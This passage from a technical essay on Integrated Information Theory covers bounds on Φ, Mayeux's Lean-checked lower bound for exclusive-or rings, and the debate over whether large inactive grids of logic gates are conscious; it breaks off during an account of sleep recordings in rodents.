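Bound III accounts for the competition between mechanisms of the same size. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi have no closed formula for it, so they calculate it numerically. Under this bound, the sum of φ_d grows almost exactly as 2^N, about as fast as the number of mechanisms. The average φ_d therefore barely changes as the network grows, whereas under Bound I it would grow with the square of N.

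The sum of φ_r still grows doubly exponentially under Bound III. The competition greatly weakens the distinctions, but it does not reduce the number of ways to combine them. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi suspect from their numerical results that Bound III might hold for every network, but this remains unproved.

### The networks they tested

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also built networks designed to come close to Bound III. For a chosen mechanism size K, a unit will be OFF at the next step if it and at least K − 1 other units are OFF now, and ON otherwise. When the whole network is OFF, the state of any K units is therefore enough to keep those units OFF, as it was for the pairs in the three-unit example. They call this the high-selectivity construction.

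For each network size from four to eight units, they built one network for every possible K and analysed it with PyPhi, a software package for IIT. The sum of φ_d came very close to Bound III. In the larger networks, it was highest when K was about half of N. Large mechanisms can each have a higher φ, but medium-sized ones are much more numerous. In their numerical calculation for twelve units, the best size was seven. There are fewer groups of seven units (792) than of six (924), but the higher φ of each group of seven more than makes up for this.

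The construction also gives high cause values, because a unit can be OFF only if it was OFF one step earlier. If a group of K units is OFF now, its members' past states are therefore as certain as their next states. Each distinction's φ_d is the smaller of its cause and effect values, and Zaeemzadeh and Tononi found that the sum of φ_d was the same as the sum of the effect values alone.

They compared these networks with two kinds of random network. In one, every transition was certain but chosen at random, and in the other, the transition probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. They ran each kind 100 times and kept the best result. They also included a seven-unit network based on the Hamming code, a method for correcting errors in digital data, which the physicist Max Tegmark had discussed in connection with integrated information. At each step, this network moves to the valid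 code word closest to its present state.

Deterministic networks generally had a higher sum of φ_d than nondeterministic ones, as expected if a high φ_d requires near-certainty. In the high-selectivity networks, the sum of φ_d grew exponentially with N and the sum of φ_r grew super-exponentially. These results support the predicted growth rates, but they come only from networks small enough for exact calculation and do not prove that the rates hold for larger ones.

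### Why large purviews matter more than strong distinctions

A network with a higher sum of φ_d did not always have a higher sum of φ_r. Bound II is higher than Bound III for distinctions but lower for relations. Under Bound III the distinctions are weaker, but every cause covers the whole network, so all the distinctions overlap.

The formula for the relations over one unit explains the reversal. Suppose ten distinctions share a unit, each with a φ_d per unit of 1. Their total S is 10, and the relations over that unit contribute 1,013 ibits. If twenty distinctions share the unit and their total S is only 1, the relations contribute about 52,400 ibits. Doubling the number of distinctions raises the contribution about fiftyfold, even though S falls to a tenth of its former value.

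Larger purviews have this effect because they let each unit belong to more distinctions. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi conclude that densely connected, grid-like networks are the best candidates for a very high Φ. In a regular grid, many groups of units have the same pattern of connections, so their distinctions are more likely to have the equal φ_d per unit that makes relations strongest. Randomly wired networks lack this regularity. The paper does not prove that any particular grid comes close to the upper bound.

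This also makes Φ a strange measure of how much is at stake for a mind. Φ can rise greatly when every distinction becomes ten times weaker, if the weakened distinctions overlap more, even though such a change would ordinarily count as a loss.

### Are these networks complexes?

The upper bound applies to every network of N on–off units in any state, provided that the units' next states are independent given the network's present state. It holds whether or not the network is a complex, the kind of network that IIT considers conscious.

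The high-selectivity results are more restricted because they hold in one favourable state, with every unit OFF. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi leave open how a network could have high integrated information in several states. They also say their results apply even to networks that do not meet all of IIT's requirements for consciousness. Mayeux notes that the 2024 paper does not show that its constructions are complexes.

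This follows from the rule for the units and the 2023 definition of φ_s. Suppose K is smaller than N and all units are OFF. Cut all the connections from one unit to the others. Each of the others still has N − 2 OFF units besides itself and needs only K − 1 of them to stay OFF. Every unit therefore stays OFF with certainty, so the cut makes no difference and φ_s is zero. The same argument applies to any set of two or more units within the network. According to IIT, the network is then at best a collection of single-unit complexes, and the large sum does not measure anyone's consciousness. The argument also covers the networks with K near N/2, which have the highest sum of φ_d.

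When K = N, however, a unit stays OFF only if every unit is OFF, so severing any connection loses a full bit. φ_s reaches its maximum of N(N − 1), which no smaller set can match, so the whole network is a complex under the 2023 definition.

Its Φ also appears to be enormous. If any one unit is OFF, every unit must have been OFF a step earlier, so every mechanism has a cause that covers the whole network. All 2^N − 1 mechanisms are irreducible, and all of them overlap. The weakest are the single units, with a φ_d of 1 / 2^(N − 1), and no relation between distinctions is weaker than that. For six units, this gives a Φ of about 3 × 10^17, compared with 11,452 for the specialised lattice and a ceiling in the table about 560 times higher. The estimate comes from hand arithmetic using the 2023 definitions, with no software calculation or formal proof, so it needs an independent check.

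If all of this network's units are OFF, they stay OFF forever. If even one is ON, all of them switch ON at the next step and remain ON. In the versions with a smaller K, no unit ever changes if at least K units are OFF, and otherwise they all switch ON together. If the estimate is right, a network can come fairly close to the maximum Φ for its size while none of its units ever changes state.

The 2025 definition of φ_s rules out all of these deterministic networks. Adding a little noise to the K = N network would give it a nonzero cap on φ_s without greatly changing the strengths of its distinctions, but it would take a separate calculation to tell whether the whole network was still a complex. Mayeux's lower bound, by contrast, comes with a computer-checked proof that the network used is a complex under the 2023 definition, and each unit in that network has only three inputs.

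## A ring of exclusive-or units: the first proved lower bound

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's upper bound limits how high Φ can go, but it doesn't show that any complex has a high Φ. The bound would still hold if every complex had a Φ of a few hundred. Their high-selectivity networks don't show that a complex has a high Φ either, since most of them are not complexes.

Computing more examples would not settle this. PyPhi can analyse networks of up to about a dozen units, and we can infer little from a value for twelve units about how Φ grows in larger networks. Mayeux adds that networks with very different growth rates can look almost the same at these sizes, because the structures that drive the growth need more units to form.

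In a preprint of October 2026, Mayeux describes a simple ring that can have almost any number of units. Mayeux proves that the whole ring is a complex under the 2023 definition of φ_s, and that its Φ in one particular state exceeds a lower bound that rises steeply with the number of units. To Mayeux's knowledge, this is the first proved lower bound on Φ for networks of growing size.

### How the ring updates

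Each unit in the ring takes input from three units, itself and the next two clockwise, however large the ring is. It will be ON at the next step if an odd number of the three are ON now, and OFF otherwise. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or.

Here are two updates of a ring of eight units, numbered clockwise, with 1 for ON and 0 for OFF.

| Unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
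| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two updates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only unit 3 is ON at the start. Units 1, 2 and 3 are the only ones that read it, so they are ON after the first update. In the second update, unit 1 reads three ON units and stays ON, while unit 2 reads two and switches OFF. If all the units are ON, each reads three ON units, so the ring never changes.

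Both theorems require that N is not divisible by 3. With nine units, the pattern ON, ON, OFF fits around the ring exactly three times. Each unit then reads two ON units, so the whole ring switches OFF. The two rotated versions of the pattern also lead to the all-OFF state, as does the all-OFF state itself. The all-OFF state therefore has four possible previous states, which lowers the selectivity of its cause to one quarter. Some other states of the nine-unit ring have no possible previous state.

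If N is not divisible by 3, two different states can't lead to the same next state. Suppose two did, and mark the units in which they differ. Each group of three neighbours must contain an even number of marks. Moving the group along the ring by one unit drops one unit and adds the unit three places further on, so those two units must be either both marked or both unmarked. The marks therefore repeat every three units. Because the ring's size isn't a multiple of 3, steps of three eventually reach every unit, so either all the units are marked or none are. They can't all be marked, because each group would then contain three marks, which is an odd number. So the two states can't differ, and every state has exactly one past.

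### Why the whole ring is a complex

Mayeux's first theorem covers every N of at least 8 that isn't divisible by 3, and every state of the ring. The whole ring has a φ_s of at least 4, and every smaller set of its units has a φ_s below 4. (The theorem as printed puts the ring strictly above 4, but the proof gives only "at least 4", which is enough.)

The exclusive-or rule makes φ_s unusually easy to calculate. If a cut replaces any of a unit's inputs with noise, the unit's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the unit loses exactly one bit, however many inputs were replaced. Since every state has exactly one past, the cause side gives the same result as the effect side. The φ of a partition is therefore the number of units that lose at least one input they use.

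Finding φ_s still requires finding the weakest partition, the one with the lowest φ per possible connection severed. Mayeux derives upper limits on how many connections a partition can sever while damaging only one, two or three units, then compares these limits with a particular partition that damages four. For eight units, the limits are as follows.

| Units that lose a bit | Possible connections severed | φ per connection |
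| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | at most 16 | at least 0.125 |
| 3 | at most 26 | at least 0.115 |
| 4 (Mayeux's partition) | 36 | 0.111 |

The partition in the last row divides the ring into three arcs, or runs of neighbouring units, of sizes 2, 3 and 3. One arc keeps the inputs it uses from its clockwise neighbour. The other two lose theirs, which damages two units in each arc. No partition that damages three or fewer units has a φ per connection as low as this one's, so the weakest partition damages at least four units and φ_s is at least 4.

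Smaller sets of units are easier to cut because the ring is already broken. Cutting off an arc of the complete ring from its outside inputs damages its last two units, since both take input from beyond its end. If the unit just past the end is missing, the cut damages only the last unit, because the second-last unit no longer has any input from beyond the arc.

Take a ring of 20 units with one removed. Splitting the remaining 19 into groups of 9 and 10 can sever 90 possible connections while damaging only one unit, so the weakest partition has a φ per connection of at most 1/90. No partition of 19 units severs more than 19 × 18 = 342 connections. Their φ_s is therefore at most 342/90, or 3.8. For any proper part of m ≥ 2 units, the same argument gives:

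φ_s ≤ 4m / (m + 1)

This is always below 4, though only slightly for large parts. The difference matters because, under Marshall and colleagues' rule for ties, two overlapping sets with equally high φ_s exclude each other. If part of the ring also had a φ_s of 4, the whole ring might not be a complex.

The theorem assumes that nothing exists outside the ring. If the ring belonged to a larger network, it would also need higher system integrated information than every overlapping set that includes outside units. Mayeux also leaves out the search for the right grain that Albantakis and colleagues require, which would compare the ring with versions that group its units into macro units or combine several updates into one. The preprint's title says that the rings satisfy "all the postulates" of IIT, but the proof shows this only when the ring is compared with other sets of the original units.

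### Noise and the 2025 definition

The ring is deterministic, so its φ_s is zero under the definition of Mayner and colleagues, and neither the ring nor any part of it is a complex. A little noise seems to fix this. Suppose each of 20 units follows its rule with probability 0.966, so the whole ring reaches its expected next state with probability one half. The new term in the definition then caps the whole ring's φ_s at −log₂ 0.5 = 1 ibit. Cutting the ring at its weakest partition still loses at least 1.9 ibits, so φ_s is exactly 1 ibit.

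A smaller set contains fewer noisy units, so its next state is more predictable and its cap is lower: 0.95 for 19 units, and less for smaller sets. On this calculation, the slightly noisy ring is also a complex under the 2025 definition. The new term favours larger sets, which makes it easier for the ring to qualify. Similarly, Mayner and colleagues found that the φ_s of a six-unit network was highest at an intermediate level of noise.

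The calculation for the noisy ring was done by hand, and nobody has checked it in Lean. Noise also lowers the strength of each distinction, so the lower bound on Φ would need a new proof.

### How a few hundred arcs give a large Φ

The second theorem concerns the ring when every unit is ON. For every N of at least 8 that isn't divisible by 3:

Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For 13 units the formula gives 8.8, for 20 units about 2.7 × 10^7, and for 40 units about 1.8 × 10^46. For 11 or fewer units the result is negative, so the theorem gives no useful bound for rings that small.

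The proof relies on the ring's distinctions. A mechanism can influence a unit's next state only if it includes all three of that unit's inputs. For example, if units 0, 1 and 2 are all ON, unit 0 will be ON at the next step, but if the mechanism contains only two of them, unit 0 is as likely to be OFF as ON. Three neighbouring units are therefore the smallest mechanism with an effect. Mayeux proves that every arc of three or more units is a distinction.

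Scattered sets don't qualify. For example, in a large ring, units 0, 1 and 2 together with units 10, 11 and 12 have only the effects that the two arcs have separately, so cutting between the arcs changes nothing. Units 0, 1, 2 and 5 don't qualify either, because unit 5 doesn't complete another group of three. That leaves the arcs of 3 to N − 1 units and the whole ring, or N(N − 3) + 1 distinctions in total. A ring of 20 units has 1,048,575 possible mechanisms but only 341 distinctions.

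Even so, there are extremely many relations, because many arcs pass through the same unit. In a ring of 20 units, 9 × 9 = 81 arcs extend between one and nine units beyond any given unit on each side. That unit belongs to each arc's combined purview in the ON state, so every set of two or more of these arcs forms a relation. This makes nearly 2^81 relations over a single unit.

Each arc has a φ_d of at least 2^(−20), spread over a combined purview that Mayeux counts as at most 40 units, so each relation has a strength of at least 2^(−20) / 40. Multiplying this minimum by the number of relations gives about 5.8 × 10^16. The published figure for 20 units is lower because Mayeux rounds the 81 arcs down to N²/8, or 50, to keep the formula simple.

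The real strengths are much higher than 2^(−20). An arc of L units takes input from L + 2 units. The present states of the L units leave four possible past states for those L + 2 units, so the selectivity of the arc's cause is 1/4. Mayeux reports a φ_d of 1/4 for arcs of three units and 1/2 for nearly all longer ones. It rises to 3/2 when the arc includes all but one unit of the ring, and to 4 for the whole ring.

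### Why the growth is not doubly exponential

The ring's Φ cannot grow doubly exponentially, although Mayeux originally expected such growth and did substantial formal work towards proving it. Φ has at most one term for each set of distinctions, so doubly exponential growth would require the number of distinctions to grow exponentially. The number of arcs limits the ring to fewer than N² distinctions, and therefore fewer than 2^(N²) sets of them, so the exponent in Φ's growth can increase no faster than N².

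In this respect the ring is very different from Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's high-selectivity networks, where the number of irreducible mechanisms grows exponentially. The ring is sparse and one-dimensional, yet its Φ is enormous, so a high Φ doesn't require dense wiring. This doesn't refute their conjecture about dense grids, because the ring's Φ is far below the upper bound.

The lower bound is also very conservative. The table compares it with an estimate of the ring's actual Φ and with the upper bound for any network of the same size. The estimate comes from applying the shortcut for summing relations to the distinctions and strengths that Mayeux reports. Mayeux counted the distinctions directly for 13 units, and the estimates for 20 and 40 units assume that the same pattern continues.

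| Units | Proved floor for the ring | Estimated Φ of the ring | Ceiling for any network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 8.8 | about 2 × 10^28 | about 10^2,468 |
| 20 | 2.7 × 10^7 | about 2 × 10^66 | about 10^315,655 |
| 40 | 1.8 × 10^46 | about 10^256 | about 10^331,000,000,000 |

Multiplying the proved lower bound for 20 units by itself 40,000 times would still not reach the upper bound. The gap is this large partly because little has been proved about Φ, and partly because the ring's estimated Φ is itself far below the upper bound.

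Other networks may come much closer to the ceiling. In one, which is also a complex under the 2023 definition, a unit stays OFF only if every unit is OFF. By the same hand arithmetic as before, this network would have a Φ of about 10^315,647 for twenty units, only about eight orders of magnitude below the ceiling. A formal proof of this estimate would replace Mayeux's floor as the best evidence of how large Φ can be. However, the network would be much harder to build than a ring with three inputs per unit, because each unit needs an input from all the others.

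### What the Lean proof certifies

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks a formal proof step by step. Lean also includes tens of thousands of lines of code that help people write proofs. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, a set of university course notes, explains that bugs in that code can't make a false proof pass, because the kernel checks whatever the code produces. Mayeux reports that both theorems and all the lemmas behind them passed this check, with no unproved steps and no assumptions beyond the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

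This is strong evidence that the theorems follow from the definitions in the code. Such evidence matters for a proof with hundreds of cases, most too tedious for a human referee to check carefully. The ring library has about 9,200 lines, of which roughly 7,200 prove that the ring is a complex and about 2,000 prove the lower bound.

Lean cannot check whether the definitions in the code match those of IIT 4.0. Mayeux wrote them in a separate library of about 7,300 lines, and the proofs about the ring import that library without changing it. This prevents Mayeux from adjusting a definition to suit the ring, but an error in the library would carry over into both theorems. The library calculates relations from the overlap of combined purviews, while the IIT 4.0 paper defines them through faces, but Mayeux proved in Lean that the two methods agree for relations among two or more distinctions. Mayeux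 also compared numerical results with those from PyPhi, which other researchers wrote. This is a useful independent check, but only for small networks.

Mayeux did not formalise one result, the claim that the ring has no distinctions other than arcs (Proposition 6.2 in the preprint). Mayeux supports it with a sketch of a general argument and by checking every mechanism in rings of 8, 10, 11 and 13 units. The lower bound holds even if the claim is false, because extra distinctions could only add to Φ. But the estimates in the table and the claim that Φ does not grow doubly exponentially both depend on Proposition 6.2.

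Ties are less of a problem for this result than for the published Φ values of small networks. When several causes or effects of a mechanism tie, Mayeux's code tries every permitted choice and takes the highest resulting value as Φ, which by itself could inflate the result. The lower bound holds under any rule for ties, however, because the arcs in the proof are distinctions under every choice and their combined purviews always include the shared unit.

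Mayeux chose the network, planned the argument and fixed the statements, then used several AI language models to write the formal proofs file by file. The models also suggested some of the criteria for when a mechanism is irreducible and found counterexamples to lemmas that Mayeux had proposed. This gives little reason to doubt the theorems, because the kernel checks every proof in the same way, whoever wrote it. Human readers still need to compare the definitions with IIT 4.0 and the prose with the code. For example, the kernel couldn't catch the harmless slip between "above 4" and "at least 4", because it doesn't check the prose.

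Mayeux is the only author of both the preprint and the library of definitions. As of early October 2026, no independent review or published reply seems to have appeared.

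## Large grids of inactive logic gates: whether high Φ means more consciousness

Mayeux's ring never changes when every unit is ON, yet its Φ is enormous. Critics of IIT objected to similar results more than ten years earlier, when the theory's measure gave far smaller numbers. Their usual example is a square grid of identical, inactive logic gates. They argue that something must be wrong with the theory if enough gates would make such a grid more conscious than any person. Defenders of IIT have replied either that the grid really is conscious or that a high Φ does not amount to a lot of consciousness.

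### Aaronson's 2014 argument

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the objection famous in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014). He used an early version of Φ, which has no distinctions or relations. It splits a network into two parts, A and B, and measures how much each part's next state depends on the other part. To find A's influence on B, one fixes B's present state, sets A's state at random, and calculates the entropy of B's next state (its uncertainty in bits). That entropy is the effective information (EI) from A to B.

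value of a split = EI(A → B) + EI(B → A)

Very uneven splits have low values just because one part is small. The calculation therefore divides each value by the size of the smaller part, picks the split with the lowest result, and returns that split's original value. The most similar measure in IIT 4.0 is φ_s, which also depends on a network's weakest cut. For n variables with k states each, Aaronson's measure cannot exceed n × log₂ k bits, so his argument doesn't involve exponential growth.

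His main example is a list of n numbers between 0 and p − 1, where p is a large prime. Each update treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points, each reduced to its remainder after division by p. This mixes the numbers as thoroughly as possible, since any group of outputs depends on any group of inputs as much as the groups' sizes allow. Because the mixing is so thorough, all splits tie for weakest, but their values before normalization range from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p, so the measure is undefined.

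Aaronson broke the tie by using only half of the points and listing each value twice. This reduces the mixing, but it makes one split into equal halves the weakest, and the measure becomes (n/2) × log₂ p, half the information the list can hold. He noted the irony of having to reduce integration to get a high score. With n around 10^14, he argued, the result would exceed any plausible limit for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates polynomials, as CD players do to correct reading errors.

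Real gates can't each take input from billions of others, so Aaronson turned to expander graphs. In these networks each gate can have as few as three wires, but any group of gates connects to a larger group, and so on until the whole network is included. He didn't calculate the measure for a particular expander, but he was confident that someone could build one with a high value. He concluded that IIT implies such systems can be "unboundedly more conscious than humans are".

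### Tononi's reply

Tononi answered with a 14-page rebuttal, which Aaronson quotes and discusses in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014). Tononi objected that Aaronson hadn't used the latest version of the measure, but set this objection aside. He agreed that a large expander network of exclusive-or gates is conscious, and that a plain square grid of them is too.

Aaronson calculated that his measure is about √n for a square grid of n gates, or 1,000 for a million gates, because only about √n wires cross a cut down the middle. A single row of gates has only a few wires crossing any cut, so its value stays small however long the row is. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that the square grid can keep a value proportional to √n even when every gate is at 0 and nothing changes.

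Tononi and Aaronson disagreed about what can count as evidence. Tononi held that facts should overrule common sense, which once led people to believe that the Sun went around the Earth. Aaronson replied that the word "consciousness" gets its meaning from the clear cases of what is and isn't conscious. Similarly, if a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, people would conclude that the thermometer was wrong.

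Adam McKenty, a reader of Aaronson's blog, made a good reply to this. People can feel the heat of many objects, but each person has direct access to only one conscious system. Someone who had only ever felt the heat of an electric kettle might conclude that a frying pan could never be hot, since it has no plug. Intuitions about whether a grid of gates is conscious may be no more reliable. This reply weakens the evidence against a conscious grid but doesn't provide any evidence for one.

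As positive evidence, Tononi noted that removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, which fits the cerebellum's apparently poor integration. Aaronson thought it was inconsistent to reject intuition as evidence that the grid is unconscious but accept it for the cerebellum. Perhaps the cerebellum has a rich experience of its own that the rest of the brain can't report.

The two cases are not quite alike, because people without a cerebellum can describe their experience. Their reports are evidence about which parts of the brain contribute to the consciousness they describe, but they don't show that the cerebellum has no separate consciousness. Tononi's view of the grid needs evidence about systems that can't report anything. The philosopher Pautz (2018) describes a similar stalemate, in which critics treat the conscious grid as a reductio of IIT and proponents treat it as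 a discovery. He does not consider such objections decisive.

### Counting the patches of a grid

In IIT 4.0, a grid's Φ depends on how many of its subsets are distinctions and how much these overlap. According to Barrett and colleagues, a group of units in a grid contributes to the structure only if it forms a single connected patch. Any cut through such a patch severs some connections between its units, whereas a scattered group can be divided without severing any.

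On this rule, a two-by-two grid has 13 of 15 possible distinctions, since only the two diagonal pairs fail. A three-by-three grid has 218 of 511. Of these, 57 exclude the centre, because the eight outer units form a ring, and a ring of eight has 8 × 7 + 1 = 57 connected groups. The other 161 include the centre. These patches may include any of the four side units directly beside the centre, but can include a corner only with at least one of that corner's two neighbours. Counting the patches with zero, one, two, three and four side units gives 1 + 16 + 64 + 64 + 16 = 161.

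| Units | Non-empty subsets | Connected patches of a square grid | Connected arcs of a ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| 9 | 511 | 218 | 73 |
| 16 | 65,535 | 11,506 | 241 |

A two-by-two grid is a ring, so the counts are the same for four units. As N increases beyond four, the number of patches in a grid quickly exceeds the number of arcs in a ring. The number of arcs grows only with the square of N, because an arc's two ends determine which units it contains. A patch can have any outline, and the number of possible outlines grows exponentially.

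In a ten-by-ten grid, the units in rows 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, plus those in the left-hand column, form a connected comb. Each of the 45 remaining units lies directly below a complete row, so adding any selection of them to the comb produces another connected patch. That gives 2^45, or about 35 trillion, patches that all share the comb. If each patch is a distinction whose cause or effect includes the same comb unit in the same state, every set of two or more forms a relation. The number of such sets has about ten trillion digits. By Mayeux's count, an exclusive-or ring of 100 units has only 9,701 distinctions, and its number of possible relations has about 2,900 digits.

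If the number of distinctions sharing one unit grew exponentially, Φ would grow doubly exponentially, as Mayeux points out. Weak distinctions would not prevent this growth. If every distinction in the ten-by-ten grid had only Mayeux's minimum strength for a ring of that size, Φ would lose only about 32 of its ten trillion digits. The 2014 measure gives the same grid a value of about ten.

### Which subsets really count

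IIT calculations show that the rule about connected patches is too simple. In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) simulated a row of eight units, all OFF. Each took input from itself and, more weakly, from its immediate neighbours. They found that 133 of the 255 subsets of units were irreducible, but only 36 of the 255 are connected segments.

The other 97 subsets must have gaps. The total of 133 equals the number of subsets of a row of eight in which no gap is wider than one unit. This makes sense because the units on either side of a one-unit gap both influence the unit in the gap, so they can have a joint effect on it.

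If the same pattern holds for longer rows, the number of distinctions grows exponentially even in one dimension. A row of 20 units would have 46,345 distinctions but only 210 connected segments. Φ could then grow doubly exponentially too, provided the distinctions do not become extremely weak. So Mayeux's ring is probably limited by its exclusive-or rule rather than its shape. An exclusive-or unit is equally likely to be ON or OFF until all its inputs are fixed, but in Haun and Tononi's row, fixing just one input makes some next states more likely than others.

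The rule fails in the other direction for the exclusive-or grid that Aaronson and Tononi discussed. If each gate takes input from its four neighbours, a straight row of gates away from the edges has no effect, because it never contains all four inputs of any gate. The four gates around a single gate do have a joint effect on it, although none of them touch one another. Whole neighbourhoods can still combine in exponentially many ways, so the number of distinctions may well grow exponentially, but 218 would be the wrong count for a three-by-three grid of this kind.

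Nobody has proved that a large two-dimensional grid is a complex, which of its subsets are irreducible, or how strong they are. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi only conjecture that densely connected lattices have "hyper-astronomical" values of Φ, and Mayeux's similar expectation for the ring was wrong.

In Haun and Tononi's simulation, a unit whose inputs are all OFF is certain to stay OFF, so the next state of an inactive row is certain. Under the 2025 definition, the row's φ_s is therefore zero. The same is true of a grid of perfectly reliable exclusive-or gates.

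However, this protection fails if the gates are even slightly unreliable. If each of a million gates goes wrong once in a billion updates, the new term caps the grid's φ_s at about 0.0014 ibits, which is still above zero. As with the noisy ring, smaller parts have even lower caps, so the whole grid could still be the complex, and its Φ could remain astronomically large. It would be strange if such rare errors determined whether the grid had a vast experience or none.

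### What the grid would experience

Tononi also tried to make a conscious grid seem less absurd. In his reply to Aaronson, he wrote that someone looking at a blank wall has an experience that is "not at all empty, but contains a remarkable amount of structure". The viewer is aware of a great many places at once, and of which are close together or far apart and which lie above or to the left of others. Tononi held that something physical must account for this structure, and that a two-dimensional grid has the right kind of causes and effects to do so.

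Haun and Tononi developed this into a detailed account. They describe experienced space as a canvas of countless overlapping spots, ranging from a single point to the whole visual field. Every spot overlaps itself and contains or lies within other spots (inclusion). Every spot also partly overlaps others, and both the shared area (connection) and the combined area (fusion) are themselves spots. They derive location, size, boundary and distance from these relations. For example, a spot's location depends on which other spots it overlaps.

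Haun and Tononi then look for the same pattern in the causes and effects of a grid. The grid's distinctions correspond to the spots, and overlaps among the distinctions' causes and effects correspond to the relations between spots. A group of inactive (OFF) units can still be a distinction, just as a dark patch of sky has a place in the visual field before a star appears in it. They use small one-dimensional grids, which are easier to compute, and argue that the findings extend to two dimensions.

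The account predicts that changing the connections in a grid-like area of the brain should warp a person's sense of space, even if the activity there stays the same. Researchers could test this. *Of maps and grids* adds that a complete explanation of how a visual system fixates a bright dot would still not explain why the dot appears to lie in an extended space. This is a reasonable motive for studying structure as well as function.

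The step from a grid in the brain to a grid on its own is much larger. Aaronson objected that seeing a wall feels like something, but this doesn't mean that being a wall does. His objection is a little unfair to Tononi, because parts of the visual cortex really are organised like grids. Still, everyone who has reported an experience of space had a whole brain, so a successful test would show that grid-like areas shape conscious experience in people, but not that such an area could have an experience without the rest of the brain.

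Aaronson also asked why a row of gates should be unconscious when looking at a rope gives just as good a sense of order and position as looking at a wall. That was a fair question about the 2014 measure, but it has less force against IIT 4.0 because Mayeux's ring is one-dimensional and still has a very large Φ. IIT therefore now implies that more systems are conscious.

### One number or several

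Barrett and colleagues defend IIT without claiming that a huge grid is highly conscious. They think it is a misunderstanding to treat Φ as a one-dimensional scale of consciousness. Φ is a reading at one moment, while states such as wakefulness and dreamless sleep last much longer. They propose describing such a state with several quantities:

- the average Φ over a period, as a measure of the intensity of consciousness;
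- how much the structure of distinctions and relations varies over that period, as a measure of changing content;
- how complex that structure is, as a measure of the richness of experience.

An inactive grid would have a high average Φ but no variation. Its structure is so regular that its complexity would be minimal by any reasonable measure. Barrett and colleagues infer that the grid would experience an empty spatial field and nothing else, not even time. They therefore conclude that IIT does not attribute substantial consciousness to an inactive grid of any size.

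The argument from lack of change is the weaker part of this defense. IIT calculates Φ from a network's present state and transition probabilities, so a grid that never changes has the same high Φ at every moment. Barrett and colleagues claim that the grid would have an experience when someone first assembled it, but no further experiences while it stayed inactive. If this means that the experience ends, it is hard to see why average Φ would be high, as they also claim. If it means that a single experience continues unchanged, the grid keeps its full Φ.

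Variation over time is also something an observer measures by comparing separate moments. In IIT, even the feeling that time is passing comes from the structure at a single moment. Barrett and colleagues themselves cite work that links this feeling to networks wired as a directed chain. A suitable network could therefore feel time passing without changing, and one that changes rapidly might not have the feeling.

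It is also easy to build counterexamples that keep changing. A ring of eight exclusive-or units that starts with one unit ON never settles into a fixed state, because each state has only one possible past. Aaronson's polynomial system also keeps updating if its output feeds back into it. Neither system seems any more conscious because it is active, so a defense that relied on inactivity would not answer most of the counterexamples.

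Structural complexity is more promising because it depends on what a single experience contains. An enormous blank canvas seems simpler than a view of a crowded street. But Barrett and colleagues don't define the measure, and Φ could easily fall as structural complexity rises. Adding irregularities could make an experience more varied but lower its Φ, because the distinctions would become less equal in strength.

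This defense also conflicts with Tononi's. Tononi made the conscious grid seem plausible by stressing how much structure an empty visual field has, whereas Barrett and colleagues make it seem harmless by calling the same experience minimal. Both descriptions could be right, since a short rule can generate a vast number of spots and overlaps. Φ counts each one separately, while a measure of complexity might give a repetitive pattern a low score however often it repeats.

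It is therefore misleading to present the proposal as correcting a misunderstanding. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that IIT itself identifies Φ with the quantity of consciousness, so critics who took Φ that way had read the theory correctly. Giving up the identification changes one of the theory's claims about experience, but it leaves every formula in place, so the grid's distinctions, relations and Φ stay the same.

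There are good reasons to give up the idea that a higher Φ means more consciousness. In a comment that Horgan published in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, Pautz asked what it could mean for a simple grid to have a large amount of consciousness. The phrase can't refer to the number of experiences, their intensity, or how much information is available for thought and action. His question also applies to using average Φ as a measure of intensity. Adding gates to an inactive grid would raise its Φ, but an experience of a larger blank canvas is not obviously more intense than an experience of a smaller one.

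Barrett and colleagues give no rule for combining the quantities, so their proposal leaves open how to compare a mind with a higher average Φ to one with more varied and complex experiences. They doubt that any set of measures derived from IIT could cover everything of interest, and they expect the capacity for suffering to be among the things left out.

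## Recorded neurons, brains and digital computers

Nobody has measured Φ for a whole brain, so the average Φ that Barrett and colleagues suggest as a measure of the intensity of consciousness remains hypothetical. But researchers have computed Φ for very small models based on brain recordings. In *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, Onoda (2026) did this with the firing of individual neurons in mice and rats.

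Sleep is a natural test of IIT, which predicts a high Φ in waking and dreaming and a low Φ in dreamless sleep. People report vivid dreams mostly from REM (rapid eye movement) sleep and fewer dreams from NREM (non-REM) sleep, so Φ should fall in NREM sleep and rise again in REM sleep.

### Four groups of neurons

Onoda used existing recordings from the primary visual cortex of 19 mice, with an average of 78 neurons per session, and the frontal cortex of 11 rats, with an average of about 42. Even 42 on–off units are far too many for an exact calculation, so Onoda pooled the neurons of each session into four groups and treated each group as one unit. Onoda grouped the mouse neurons by cortical layer in one analysis and at random in a second, and grouped the rat neurons only at random.

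A group counted as ON if any of its neurons fired within a short time window, and as OFF otherwise. Four such units have 16 possible states. Onoda counted how often each state followed each other state and used these frequencies as the transition probabilities, with separate tables for wakefulness, NREM sleep and REM sleep. Onoda then used PyPhi to calculate Φ for each of the 16 states and averaged the values, weighting each state by how often it occurred in the recording.

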